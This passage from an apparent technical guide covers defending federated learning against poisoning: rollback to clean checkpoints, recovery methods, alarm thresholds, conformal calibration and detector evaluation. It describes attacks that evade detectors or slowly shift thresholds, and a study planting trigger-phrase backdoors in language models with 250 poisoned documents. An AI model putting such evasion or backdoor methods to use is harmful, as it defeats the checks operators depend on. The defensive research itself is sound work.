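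| Response in round 117 | Poisoned rounds left in the model | Error left in the prediction | Rounds of training lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject round 117 | 14 | 2.8 days | 1 |
| Restore round 115 | 13 | 2.6 days | 2 |
| Restore round 110 | 8 | 1.6 days | 7 |
| Restore round 105 | 3 | 0.6 days | 12 |
| Restore round 100 | 0 | 0 days | 17 |

Only the checkpoint from round 100 is clean. The most recent one, which an operator in a hurry would probably choose, contains almost all of the damage. If the alarm had come in round 121, the server would already have deleted the clean checkpoint to make room for the one from round 120.

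Operators therefore need to keep checkpoints for longer than the longest detection delay they expect. This delay can be long, since FLDetector averages its scores over ten rounds and a backdoor may stay hidden until somebody happens to trigger it. Storage space is rarely a good reason to delete old models. Google's word-prediction model has about 1.4 million parameters, so at four bytes each, all 3,000 versions would take up about 17 GB.

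Finding a clean checkpoint is harder. The operators know that the alarm came in round 117, but not that the attack started in round 103. They can look in the logs for the round when a client's scores began to rise, run the detector again on stored updates, or ask the flagged hospital when it last changed its software. Testing each checkpoint on trusted data would reveal the growing error for the rare disease only if that data includes patients who have it. If the evidence remains unclear, they can go back further. Restoring round 50 would discard 67 rounds of training but would protect against an attack that started much earlier than they think.

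### Restarting without the culprit

Once the operators know which client was responsible, they can exclude it and continue from a clean checkpoint. If there isn't one, the simplest solution is to retrain from scratch with the remaining clients. That repeats all the work, which may be acceptable for ten hospitals but is a heavy burden for phones.

Cao and colleagues developed a cheaper method, in which the server estimates most of the updates that the remaining clients would send during retraining. As Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, explain, the server must have stored every global model and every client's update from the original training. It then goes through the rounds again without the culprits. For each remaining client i in round t, it calculates

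estimated Δᵢ,ₜ = stored Δᵢ,ₜ + Hᵢ,ₜ (recovered wₜ − original wₜ).

As in FLDetector, the matrix H describes how an update responds to a change in the global model, but here each client has its own. Suppose that in one round of the original training, the attacker had pushed the predicted stay up to 8 days, and the hospital with 4-day stays sent −2. In the same round of the recovery, the model predicts 6 days. With H = −0.5, the estimate is −2 − 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1, which is what the hospital would send. Using the stored −2 would lower the prediction too much. When Cao and colleagues reused stored updates without correcting them, the recovered models were little better than random guessing.

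A single matrix for all clients, like FLDetector's, didn't work well for recovery and sometimes also gave models close to random guessing.

Errors in the estimates can build up, so the server asks clients for real updates in four situations:

- in the first 20 rounds, which provide the data for estimating H
- in every tenth round after that
- whenever an entry in a client's estimated update is unusually large
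- in the last five rounds

In a run of 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests add up to 222 rounds, so each client avoids up to 89% of the retraining work.

### How well FedRecover works

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on four datasets, combining client updates with a plain average, the median and the trimmed mean. In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary digits. Full retraining gave the same results, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work.

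The recovered models stayed about as accurate as retrained ones when the detector missed up to half of the attackers or wrongly excluded up to half of the honest clients. The exception was plain averaging when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers. But retraining also includes any attackers the detector missed, so matching its accuracy doesn't mean the model is clean. FedRecover also bases its estimates for those attackers on their old poisoned updates.

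Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the difference between the two models for a plain average when the detector has found all the attackers and the server doesn't check for unusually large estimates. Over many rounds, the distance between the recovered and retrained models is at most

ηM / (1 − √(1 − ημ)),

where η is the learning rate, M is the largest error in any estimated update, and μ measures how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum. For small learning rates, this is about 2M/μ. The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which neural networks generally don't have, so the experiments are the more relevant evidence.

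The greatest obstacle to using FedRecover is the history it has to store. This took up at most 200 GB in the experiments, but Cao and colleagues estimate 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds with a small image network. Stored updates are also a privacy risk if someone later breaks into the server. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, Google's phone system deliberately holds individual updates only in memory, and only until it has combined them, so that nobody in the data centre can attack a log of them. FedRecover would not work there, or in any system where secure aggregation hides individual updates. It is better suited to a group of hospitals that agree to let the server keep their updates.

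### Storing less history

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Crab, which stores only part of the training history and doesn't return to the initial model. The server divides training into periods in which the loss falls by a fixed percentage. Within each period, it keeps the history from the rounds that changed the global model most and the clients that contributed most to those changes.

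Once the detector has identified the malicious clients, Crab calculates how strongly they influenced each stored model. It restores the most recent model whose influence score is below a chosen limit. In the timeline above, a loose limit might accept the model from round 105, which includes three poisoned rounds, while a strict one would require going back to round 100. Operators therefore need to know which clients carried out the attack, but not exactly when it began. Jiang and colleagues report faster recovery and lower memory use than earlier methods.

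*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) limits storage differently, by working within a fixed-length window of rounds. Clients send real updates in the first rounds of each window, and the server estimates most of the rest. This probably has the same drawback as deleting old checkpoints, because an attack that began before the window would already have affected the model that recovery starts from.

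A server with its own clean data could instead repair the poisoned model by training it further on that data. In tests by Cao and colleagues, this method needed about 1,000 clean digits to match FedRecover. It worked much less well when the server's mix of digits differed from the clients'.

### What platforms offer

Google's federated learning system for phones has automatic monitors that alert engineers when measurements deviate substantially from normal. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, the measurements include how often and how long devices train, how much memory they use, how many devices the server rejects and which errors occur. The monitors have detected devices training when they shouldn't and dropping out more often than expected. These are operational problems, and the published examples don't include poisoning.

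The system also abandons a round if too few devices report back, and it restarts from the last completed round after certain server failures. When a round ends, it saves the combined model and summary statistics, which an operator could use to roll back the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that continuous monitoring and other necessary safeguards may cost too much for smaller organisations.

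NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source platform often used by hospitals, gives operators manual controls. *Operating NVFLARE* lists commands to abort a job everywhere, on the server alone or on a single client, to copy a job under a new number, and to restart or shut down the server and the clients. It lists no command to pause or resume a job or to restore an earlier model. To return to round 100, an operator would have to abort the job and submit a new one that starts from the saved model.

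There seems to be no public description of a production system that automatically pauses training when it detects possible poisoning. Some companies may have such systems without publishing the details. BaFFLe and FedTrident automatically reject suspicious models, but both are research systems.

### Who should authorise a restart

A pause can be automatic because a mistaken one only delays training. Restarting may let an attacker back in, so it needs approval from a person, preferably not the engineer who is under pressure to finish the training. In a group of hospitals, the owner of the model and the head of security could decide together. The flagged hospital should supply evidence but not have a vote.

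Some recent guidance covers how to prepare for such a decision. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) counts rollback, audit logs and clear accountability among the most important practices. GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management*, part of a deployment guide from July 2026, recommends keeping a register of every model's settings, participating clients and test results, along with the version to restore if the model proves corrupted. The guide's operations chapter also says to back up approved models, audit logs and emergency contact details.

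The people who approve the restart should see evidence of what caused the alarm, because the right action depends on the cause. They should also see evidence of which rounds were affected and why the chosen checkpoint is likely to be clean. They need the restored model's results for each class and each hospital, because an overall average can hide a problem at one site. If the operators have changed the detector, they should rerun it on the updates from the incident to check that it now raises the alarm earlier.

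| Cause of the alarm | Action before the restart |
|---|---|
| A hospital recorded hours instead of days | Correct the records, restore a checkpoint from before the error, and readmit the hospital |
| An attacker controlled a client | Remove the client, cancel its access, and restore a clean checkpoint or retrain |
| An honest hospital has unusual patients | Record an exception for this hospital and continue from the current model |
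| A hostile client voted against clean models | Take away its vote and continue from the last model the server accepted |
| Nobody can find the cause | Restore a checkpoint from well before the first unusual score and watch the next rounds closely |

The last case is the hardest, because the operators can't prove that the danger has passed. If they wait for proof, an attacker who leaves no traces can keep training stopped indefinitely. Before training begins, they should agree on how long a pause without a known cause may last and who may end it.

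## Setting the threshold as clients and data are added

Every false alarm wastes something, from a few minutes of an engineer's time to a day of training, and the threshold largely determines how many false alarms occur. A threshold that suits ten hospitals can fail when the system grows to 1,000 clients, when each hospital holds more records, or when a different kind of hospital joins. Growth is therefore a hard test of the first premise, that honest updates fall within a predictable range.

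### Choosing between missed attacks and false alarms

Suppose a detector gives every update a score. Honest scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Poisoned scores have the same spread but a mean of 3. The two distributions overlap, so every threshold either flags some honest updates or misses some poisoned ones.

The table shows a round with 999 honest clients and one hostile client. A false flag counts as 1 unit of loss, perhaps ten minutes of an engineer's time, and a missed poisoned update counts as 100 units.

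| Threshold | Honest updates flagged | Chance of missing the poisoned update | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158.5 | 2.3% | 161 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 15.9% | 39 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 50.0% | 51 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 84.1% | 84 |

The cost is lowest where a slightly higher threshold would save as much in false alarms as it would add in missed attacks. For these two distributions, that point is

t = 1.5 + ⅓ ln(honest clients × cost of a false flag / (hostile clients × cost of a miss)).

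Here the fraction is 999 / 100, so t is about 2.3 and the expected loss is 35. If a missed update carried a loss of 1,000 units, the best threshold would fall to 1.5. If instead a flag paused all training, and a wrong pause and a missed update each carried a loss of 100, it would rise to 3.8. An operator can therefore use several thresholds on the same score, with a low one for logging, a higher one for dropping an update and the highest for a pause.

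The calculation needs the distribution of poisoned scores, which defenders rarely know. It also assumes that the attacker ignores the threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep scores just below it, and lowering it then only limits the damage each update does.

### False alarms multiply with the number of clients

A common threshold is three standard deviations above the mean. Only 0.135% of normally distributed honest scores exceed it. But the probability of at least one false alarm in a round grows with the number of independent clients, n, and equals 1 − (1 − 0.00135)ⁿ.

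| Clients per round | Clean rounds with a false alarm at 3 standard deviations | Threshold that lowers this to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 3.1 |
| 100 | 13% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 4.3 |

The higher threshold weakens detection. If poisoned scores average 3, a threshold of 3 catches half of them and a threshold of 4.3 only about a tenth.

These figures also depend heavily on the shape of the distribution far from its centre, where there is little data to check it. Suppose honest scores follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails, scaled to the same standard deviation. About 0.14% of them then exceed 4.3 standard deviations, and 1,000 clients again produce a false alarm in roughly three rounds out of four, so correcting for the number of clients would have achieved almost nothing.

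Scores from honest clients may not be independent. A software release that changes how every phone trains can push many of their scores over the threshold in the same round. False alarms then come in bursts, and a server that pauses after several flags may respond to a burst as if it were a coordinated attack.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false flags if attackers are rare. Suppose one client in 1,000 is hostile, and the detector flags 99% of poisoned updates and 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 clients, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 flags, or 9%, are right.

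| Share of hostile clients | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The last row is the upper limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning on phones. Catching every attacker would hardly change these results, but lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would make half of the flags correct when one client in 1,000 is hostile.

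If false flags were independent from round to round, requiring two flags before excluding a client would raise the share to 91%. But false flags are not independent for honest clients with unusual data, such as the hospital with the rare disease.

### Setting the threshold by the share of wrong flags

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are wrong. It shows how much of an investigator's time false alarms will take up, and a server can set its threshold to control this rate directly. *ByMI* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without assuming a distribution for the scores.

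1. Each client splits its data randomly in half and sends one gradient from each half.
2. The server estimates the centre of the honest gradients with a robust rule, using only the gradients from the first halves.
3. It subtracts this centre from both of a client's gradients and takes the dot product of the two results, after rescaling the entries. This is the client's score, W.
4. It flags every client whose W is at least L, where L is the smallest positive value for which (1 + number of scores at or below −L) / (number of scores at or above L) is no more than the target.

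If honest clients have IID data, their gradients differ from the centre only by chance. The two halves deviate independently, so W is negative about as often as it is positive. The number of very negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many honest clients have very positive scores. With 20 scores above L and one below −L, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets with up to 149 clients, a tenth of them hostile, and a target false discovery rate of 10%. The measured rate was between 5% and 10%, and the detector caught between 76% and 100% of the hostile clients. A rival method that assumed approximately normal scores had a false discovery rate of 54% to 89%. These measurements cover only the first round of training.

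The method is less suitable for hospitals. At a target of 10%, the formula must flag at least ten clients or none, because the numerator is at least 1, so in a group of ten it would flag everyone or no one. The hospital with the rare disease would also get a very high score, because both halves of its data deviate by about +12 and the product is 144. A model poisoner could avoid a high score by sending +30 for one half and −6 for the other. The average is still +12, but the product is −180.

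*Distributed Multiple Testing with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) studies a related weakness, in which an attacker captures some of a network's nodes and corrupts the test results they report.

### TinyGuard's threshold sweep

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) report in *TinyGuard* that their detector hardly needs tuning. The server reduces each update to a short list of statistics, including its norms, the share of its size in each layer and the share of entries close to zero. It then measures how far each client's list is from the median list, and flags updates whose distance is more than λ MADs above the median distance.

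The experiments used handwritten digits, with 20% of clients reversing the sign of their updates, and varied λ, the number of clients, and how uneven the data was. A lower distribution parameter means more uneven data.

| Clients | λ | Distribution parameter | Accuracy | Detection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 67.8% | 0.800 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 69.8% | 0.798 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 68.9% | 0.800 |
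| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 80.8% | 0.801 |
| 150 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 82.7% | 0.801 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 64.6% | 0.811 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 30.6% | 0.810 |

Mahdavi and colleagues take the stable precision as evidence that neither the threshold nor the size of the system matters much. But precision normally means the share of flags that are correct, which should rise with the threshold. If scores are normally distributed, a λ of 2.5 flags about 5% of honest clients and a λ of 10 flags almost none. The reported precision of 0.80 is also exactly the share of honest clients in the test. If "precision" here means the share of accepted clients who are honest, a detector that flagged nobody would score the same. The true and false positive rates would settle the question, but the paper gives neither.

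Accuracy in the sweep is also much lower than the 95.3% the paper reports elsewhere for the same attack, dataset, number of clients and share of attackers. The sweep is therefore weak evidence that a threshold can stay the same as a system grows.

The paper also tests an attacker who knows the statistics and imitates them. When the attacker prioritized stealth, the cosine similarity between the attacker's update and the harmful direction fell from 0.33 to 0.07. Mahdavi and colleagues compare 0.07 to random noise, but two random directions in a model with 10,000 parameters typically have a similarity of only about 0.01. Small changes in the same direction every round can also add up, as they do in PoisonedFL.

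### Four kinds of growth

A federated system can grow in several ways, and each affects honest updates differently.

| What grows | Size of honest updates | Direction of honest updates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of similar clients | Unchanged for each client, but the largest in a round increases | Unchanged |
| Data per client | Less chance variation, but often longer updates | Closer to what each client's own data favour |
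| Range of populations | A second typical size may appear | A second typical direction may appear |
| Classes or tasks | Jumps at first, then shrinks | Towards parameters that have no history |

Adding more clients of the same kind doesn't change the range for each client, but the server receives more extreme values. The largest of 10 normally distributed scores averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.2, so the limit on individual updates should become looser. Going from 10 to 1,000 clients also cuts the chance variation in the average update to a tenth, so a limit on the combined update should become stricter.

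More data per client reduces the random variation in each update. But clients usually make a fixed number of passes over their data, so twice as many records mean twice as many training steps. In the length-of-stay model, local training closes half the gap to the local average. Twice as many steps would close three quarters of it, so the hospital with 4-day stays would send −1.5 instead of −1. An old limit of 1.2 would now flag the hospital, although its patients haven't changed. Longer local training also tends to increase client drift. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) explains that differences in data make local updates deviate systematically from the direction that would be best for everyone.

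When a new population joins, honest updates can split into two groups. Suppose children's hospitals with 2-day stays join the ten ordinary hospitals from the earlier all-honest round, and each children's hospital sends −2. If the limit is the median plus three scaled MADs, the server flags all the children's hospitals when there are one, two or three of them. With four, the limit rises from 1.34 to 2.21 and the server flags none. The first hospitals of a new kind therefore get the most false alarms, and once enough of them have joined, an attacker among the old hospitals can also send larger updates without being flagged.

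New classes or tasks disrupt calibration the most. Suppose the hospitals also begin to predict days in intensive care, and the model's prediction starts at 0 while the real average is 2. In the first round, every hospital sends about +1 for the new parameter. These updates don't cancel out, so the combined update also jumps by about 1. Earlier scores don't cover this parameter, so the server has to calibrate again from the beginning.

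The first premise can therefore hold for a particular group of clients, task and amount of local training, but growth that changes any of these can move the range.

### Rolling quantiles, client groups and trial periods

A rolling quantile sets the threshold from the scores of recent rounds. To flag one honest update in 1,000, the server needs at least 1,000 recent scores. A thousand phones supply that many in one round, but ten hospitals take 100 rounds. If training runs once a night, scores from before the hospitals grew still affect the threshold months later. Hostile clients can also raise the threshold once they supply more than 0.1% of the scores, for the same reason that they can raise a limit set by quantile matching.

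A separate baseline for each group of clients handles new populations better. Children's hospitals would then only need to resemble each other, and the limit for ordinary hospitals could stay strict. But each baseline is then based on fewer scores, and an attacker may choose the group with the widest range of scores. A group of two has no majority, so if its members disagree, the server can't tell which one is unusual.

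The server can also form groups automatically. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2022) describes FedDrift, which creates a new model when it detects that clients' data have changed. With a very sensitive setting, FedDrift raised three false alarms at once and created three unnecessary models, but its clustering step merged them back into the original within two time steps. A wrong split is therefore easier to undo than a wrong exclusion, because the clients' data stay in use.

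A trial period lets a new client train for some rounds while the server scores its updates without adding them to the model. The server therefore has scores from a new population before that population can change the model or the threshold. However, a trial delays the use of honest data, and an attacker can easily behave well until it ends. Trials are also of little use with phones that take part only once.

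### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns any score into a false positive rate without assuming a normal distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the method for detecting outliers in general. The server first collects n scores from honest updates that it did not use to build the detector. For a new update, it computes

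p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

If exactly one of 99 calibration scores is higher than the new score, p is 2/100. A server that flags every update with a p of at most 1% will flag at most 1% of honest updates on average.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines as meaning that reordering the observations does not change their joint probability distribution. In effect, a new score must be another draw from the same source as the calibration scores. Adding clients and data often breaks this condition. Scores from children's hospitals are not exchangeable with those from ordinary hospitals, nor are update sizes from early training with later ones, because honest updates shrink as training proceeds. Dividing each score by the round's median may correct for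 the shrinking, but not for a new population.

With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a strict threshold needs a lot of clean data. To limit false alarms to one clean round in 100, a server needs about 100,000 calibration scores if it has 1,000 clients and about 1,000 if it has ten. In both cases, collecting them takes about 100 clean rounds. The server could instead calibrate on the highest score from each of 99 clean rounds. This works even if clients' scores within a round depend on each other, as long as the rounds are exchangeable.

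The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 scores and a 1% threshold, the actual false positive rate exceeds 2% for about one calibration set in seven. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, say 95%, but these detect fewer outliers.

Since all clients in a round share one calibration set, their p-values are not independent. Bates and colleagues show that this can invalidate a test of the whole round. Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into one test, has a false positive rate of about 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when a large system checks three times as many updates as it has calibration scores. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. It sorts the p-values of m clients, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most k/m times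 the target, and flags those k clients. Flagging a single attacker among 1,000 clients at a target of 10% requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, and thus at least 9,999 calibration scores.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why existing methods for controlling false discoveries can work despite this dependence. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds on the share of wrong flags. These bounds hold for all thresholds at once, so an operator could choose the threshold after seeing the results.

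All of these methods need clean calibration scores. If 10 of 999 calibration scores come from an attacker and are very high, no update that scores below them can get a p of 1% or less. An attacker with about 1% of the calibration data can therefore disable a 1% threshold. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) filters out hostile clients before calibrating a model's predictions, by keeping the clients whose scores are most alike. The filter requires the number of honest clients as an input and, like other comparisons between clients, may remove an honest one with unusual data. *GShield* (2025) learns a baseline of honest behaviour statistically, without a separate clean dataset, but the baseline can be no cleaner than the updates it comes from.

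### How slow poisoning retrains the threshold

If a threshold adapts as clients and data are added, an attacker can also shift it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how quickly this can happen. Their detector, meant for network intrusions, flags any point further than a fixed radius from the average of earlier points. The attacker moves the average by placing each new point just inside the radius, in the direction it wants the average to go.

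If the detector averages over a fixed window of n points and the attacker supplies every new point, i new points move the average by i/n radii. With a window of 100, the attacker needs 300 points to move it by three radii. If the detector instead keeps every point and started with n, i new points move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Starting from 100 points, the same shift then takes at least 1,909 new ones. But a detector that keeps every point also adapts very slowly to honest growth.

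Limiting the attacker's share helps much more. If a share ν of the points is hostile and honest points keep arriving around the original centre, the expected shift never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν) radii,

however long the attack lasts. One hostile hospital in ten can move the centre by 0.11 radii. With a radius of 2, the highest update the server accepts rises from 2 to 2.22 on average. This bound assumes that the server never rejects honest points. Kloft and Laskov also analyse a detector that reloads a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning when its false positive rate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1%, the maximum expected shift for one hostile hospital in ten is 0.12 radii.

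The bound applies only if the radius is fixed. If the server also learns the radius from the clients' updates, attackers may widen the range as well as move it. BaFFLe's look-back window has a similar weakness, since each accepted model helps define what counts as normal.

An operator can limit the damage by giving each hospital equal weight in the baseline, however many updates it sends. The server can also wait before adding new scores to the baseline, so that it can still discard them if an alarm comes late. A cap on the threshold's total movement since the last human review prevents many small changes from adding up to a large one. The server should save the detector's state with each checkpoint, because restoring a clean model with a poisoned threshold would let the same attack through again.

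However, reloading a safe state has a drawback as the federation grows. When children's hospitals join, false alarms rise, so the server returns to the old baseline and stops learning just when it needs to learn from the new hospitals' data.

### Telling drift from attack

The word "drift" also refers to changes in clients' data over time. *Shift Happens* (2025) distinguishes abrupt shifts from gradual drift, and both can occur in honest clients' data. A hospital's data may change abruptly when it buys a new scanner, or gradually as its patients get older. Attacks can also be abrupt, as in model replacement, or gradual, as in PoisonedFL, so a defender can't tell from the speed of a change whether it is an attack.

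The effect of a harmful update may not reveal its cause. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) notes that the same kind of harm can come from an attacker or from a client with labelling errors or changed data. The paper proposes a way to detect clients whose data differ from the others' without looking at the data. Such a method can identify which client has changed, but somebody still has to find out why.

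Experiments outside federated learning suggest that slow changes are hard to detect. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots and measured how well a model could still predict the next reading. Detectors found almost no drift below a certain rate and almost all drift above it. Within each environment, that rate varied predictably with the detector's settings, but the relationship did not carry over well to the others. In one environment, detectors raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift. Each run ended 700 steps after the drift began, so longer runs might have revealed slower changes. Still, the results suggest that reusing a threshold after a change of task is risky.

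Operators can often get better evidence from outside the updates. Maintenance records may show that a hospital changed its software on the day its score rose. If several unrelated hospitals change in the same week, the cause may plausibly be a new disease or coding standard, but coordinated attackers can also produce this pattern. The most useful check is probably a small set of independently verified cases from the changed population. An honest update should improve predictions for those cases, while a backdoored update may not change them. Operators should be wary of accepting changes just because they look like ordinary variation, since the occasional attacks in *STAIN-FL* also looked that way.

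Published error rates for distinguishing drift from attacks seem to be scarce. A detector meant to distinguish them needs to be tested on both, because high accuracy on attacks alone does not show whether it would mistake a hospital's new scanner for an attack.

### Why a tolerance should not be only a percentage

As clients and data are added, the same tolerated share of poison also allows more poisoned samples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, studied poisoning in language models trained in one place, not by federated learning. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, a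 trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with a different backdoor and in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model. In one of these experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

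A limit of 0.001% poisoned text would protect the smallest model from this attack but not the largest. For the smallest model, it would allow about 71 poisoned documents, fewer than in an attack that failed. For the largest, it would allow about 1,550, six times as many as the attack needed.

The number 250 does not carry over to federated learning. A server averages many clients' updates and may clip them first, and a single scaled-up update can do far more than one document. If the server picks a fixed number of phones from a growing population, a fixed number of hostile phones will also take part less often. But a tolerance set as a percentage can still hide growth in the number of hostile updates. If 0.01% of phones are hostile and the server picks 50 per round, about 2.5 hostile updates reach it in 500 rounds. If it picks 5,000 per round at the same percentage, about 250 do. Operators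 should therefore also limit the expected number of hostile updates in a whole training run, and recalculate that number whenever they add clients or rounds.

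## Testing a detector before and after the data grow

The error rates reported in the paper that introduced a detector depend on the data, the attacks and the number of clients in the experiment, and they can change greatly when any of these changes. Operators therefore have to test the detector on their own system, and test it again as the system grows.

### How the choice of test changes the result

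In *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (2023), Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and questioned their experimental setups. In a larger follow-up, *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), they counted six weak choices across 50 papers and retested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. Most of the retests used the attack by Fang and colleagues, with 20% of clients hostile.

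| Weak choice | Share of papers | Result with that choice | Result after changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only on MNIST digits | About 30% | The trimmed mean loses at most 2 points of accuracy | It loses up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| Giving clients IID data | About 50% | The trimmed mean keeps 84% accuracy on clothing images | It keeps 59% when the data are very uneven |
| Using FedSGD, in which clients take one training step per round | About 40% | The attack cuts accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% | With federated averaging, it cuts accuracy from 98% to 96% |
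| Ignoring large device networks | 76% | With 20% of clients hostile, a text model suffers badly | With under 2% hostile, it shows no damage even under a plain average |
| Using only simple attacks | About 40% | FLDetector catches every attacker on MNIST | It catches none when the attack targets FLDetector itself |
| Reporting only overall accuracy | 96% | A model under attack scores 48% on unbalanced data | Its average over the ten classes is 27% |

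Some of these choices favour the attacker. Slow training gives an attacker more rounds to do damage, and a test with 20% hostile clients overstates the danger to a phone network. The text model was trained on posts by about 342,000 Stack Overflow users, but the only attack tried on it aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the result doesn't rule out a backdoor planted by a few phones.

FLDetector made no errors on MNIST or the clothing images, even after Khan and colleagues added some noise to the data. On FEMNIST, where each client has one person's handwriting, it flagged no clients, so its true and false positive rates were both 0%.

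The attack on FLDetector exploits the detector's predictions of each client's next update. A hostile client calculates the same prediction and adds a harmful change about as large as the clients' average prediction error. FLDetector missed at least some attackers in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset, training method and share of attackers. In one MNIST test, it missed all the attackers and flagged 45% of the honest clients. The attackers knew every client's updates, which few real attackers would.

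Such errors also affect recovery. On FEMNIST, an attack cut accuracy from 82% to 66%. When the detector missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly excluded 30% of the honest clients, FedRecover raised accuracy to only 67%. Cao and colleagues had found that FedRecover tolerates such errors, but they compared it with retraining, whereas Khan and colleagues compared it with an unattacked model. Khan and colleagues also found that, with the same number of real client updates, retraining from scratch reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 76% for FedRecover.

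### Which rankings hold across settings

FLPoison, an open-source benchmark, is probably the broadest comparison of defences so far. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to run 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two training methods and both IID and uneven data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table shows averages for some of the defences. DnC finds the direction in which updates differ most and removes those that lie furthest along it.

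| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Success of targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
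| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

FLTrust and DnC had the highest accuracy under model poisoning on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and FLAME were among the five best defences against targeted attacks on both. But FLTrust went from being the best defence against targeted attacks on MNIST to one of the weaker ones on CIFAR-10, while DnC did much better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Multi-Krum was less accurate than a plain average on one dataset and more accurate on the other.

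FLTrust's trusted data also came from the same distribution as the clients' data, an advantage that many operators will lack. On uneven data, it kept about 80% accuracy under model poisoning, compared with about 66% for the next best defences. When the share of attackers among 50 clients rose from 10% to 48% on MNIST, Krum lost about 35% of its accuracy and FLAME about 20%, while FLTrust and DnC lost about 1%.

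The ranking of the attacks also changed between datasets. *A Little Is Enough* cut average accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 57.6%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the formula that sets the size of the attack's shift, and recommend tuning the size by hand. Random noise and reversed signs were among the most damaging attacks overall, so a test should include simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones. FLPoison measures accuracy and attack success, but not how many honest clients a defence would exclude.

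ByzFL, an open-source library by González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), tunes two of its attacks automatically. In each round, it tries a range of sizes for each attack and keeps the size that moves the combined update furthest from the honest average. For its main score, ByzFL records the highest accuracy the model reaches in training under each attack, then reports the lowest of these results.

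If one defence reaches 85%, 84% and 30% under three attacks and another reaches 65%, 64% and 63%, the first has the higher average, but an attacker can choose the attack that holds it to 30%. In the library's published example, a trimmed mean withstood the tuned version of *A Little Is Enough* but did poorly under two other attacks. González and colleagues do not rank defences. Alongside this score, operators should record the accuracy of the final model, which may be far below its peak, and test with backdoors, which are not among the attacks the paper lists.

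Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. The Stack Overflow test used a small language model, and Mahdavi and colleagues tested TinyGuard on a small vision transformer with LoRA adapters, so clients trained only a small set of added parameters. Mahdavi and colleagues leave large transformer models for future work. Error rates measured on handwritten digits may not apply when a team fine-tunes a large language model.

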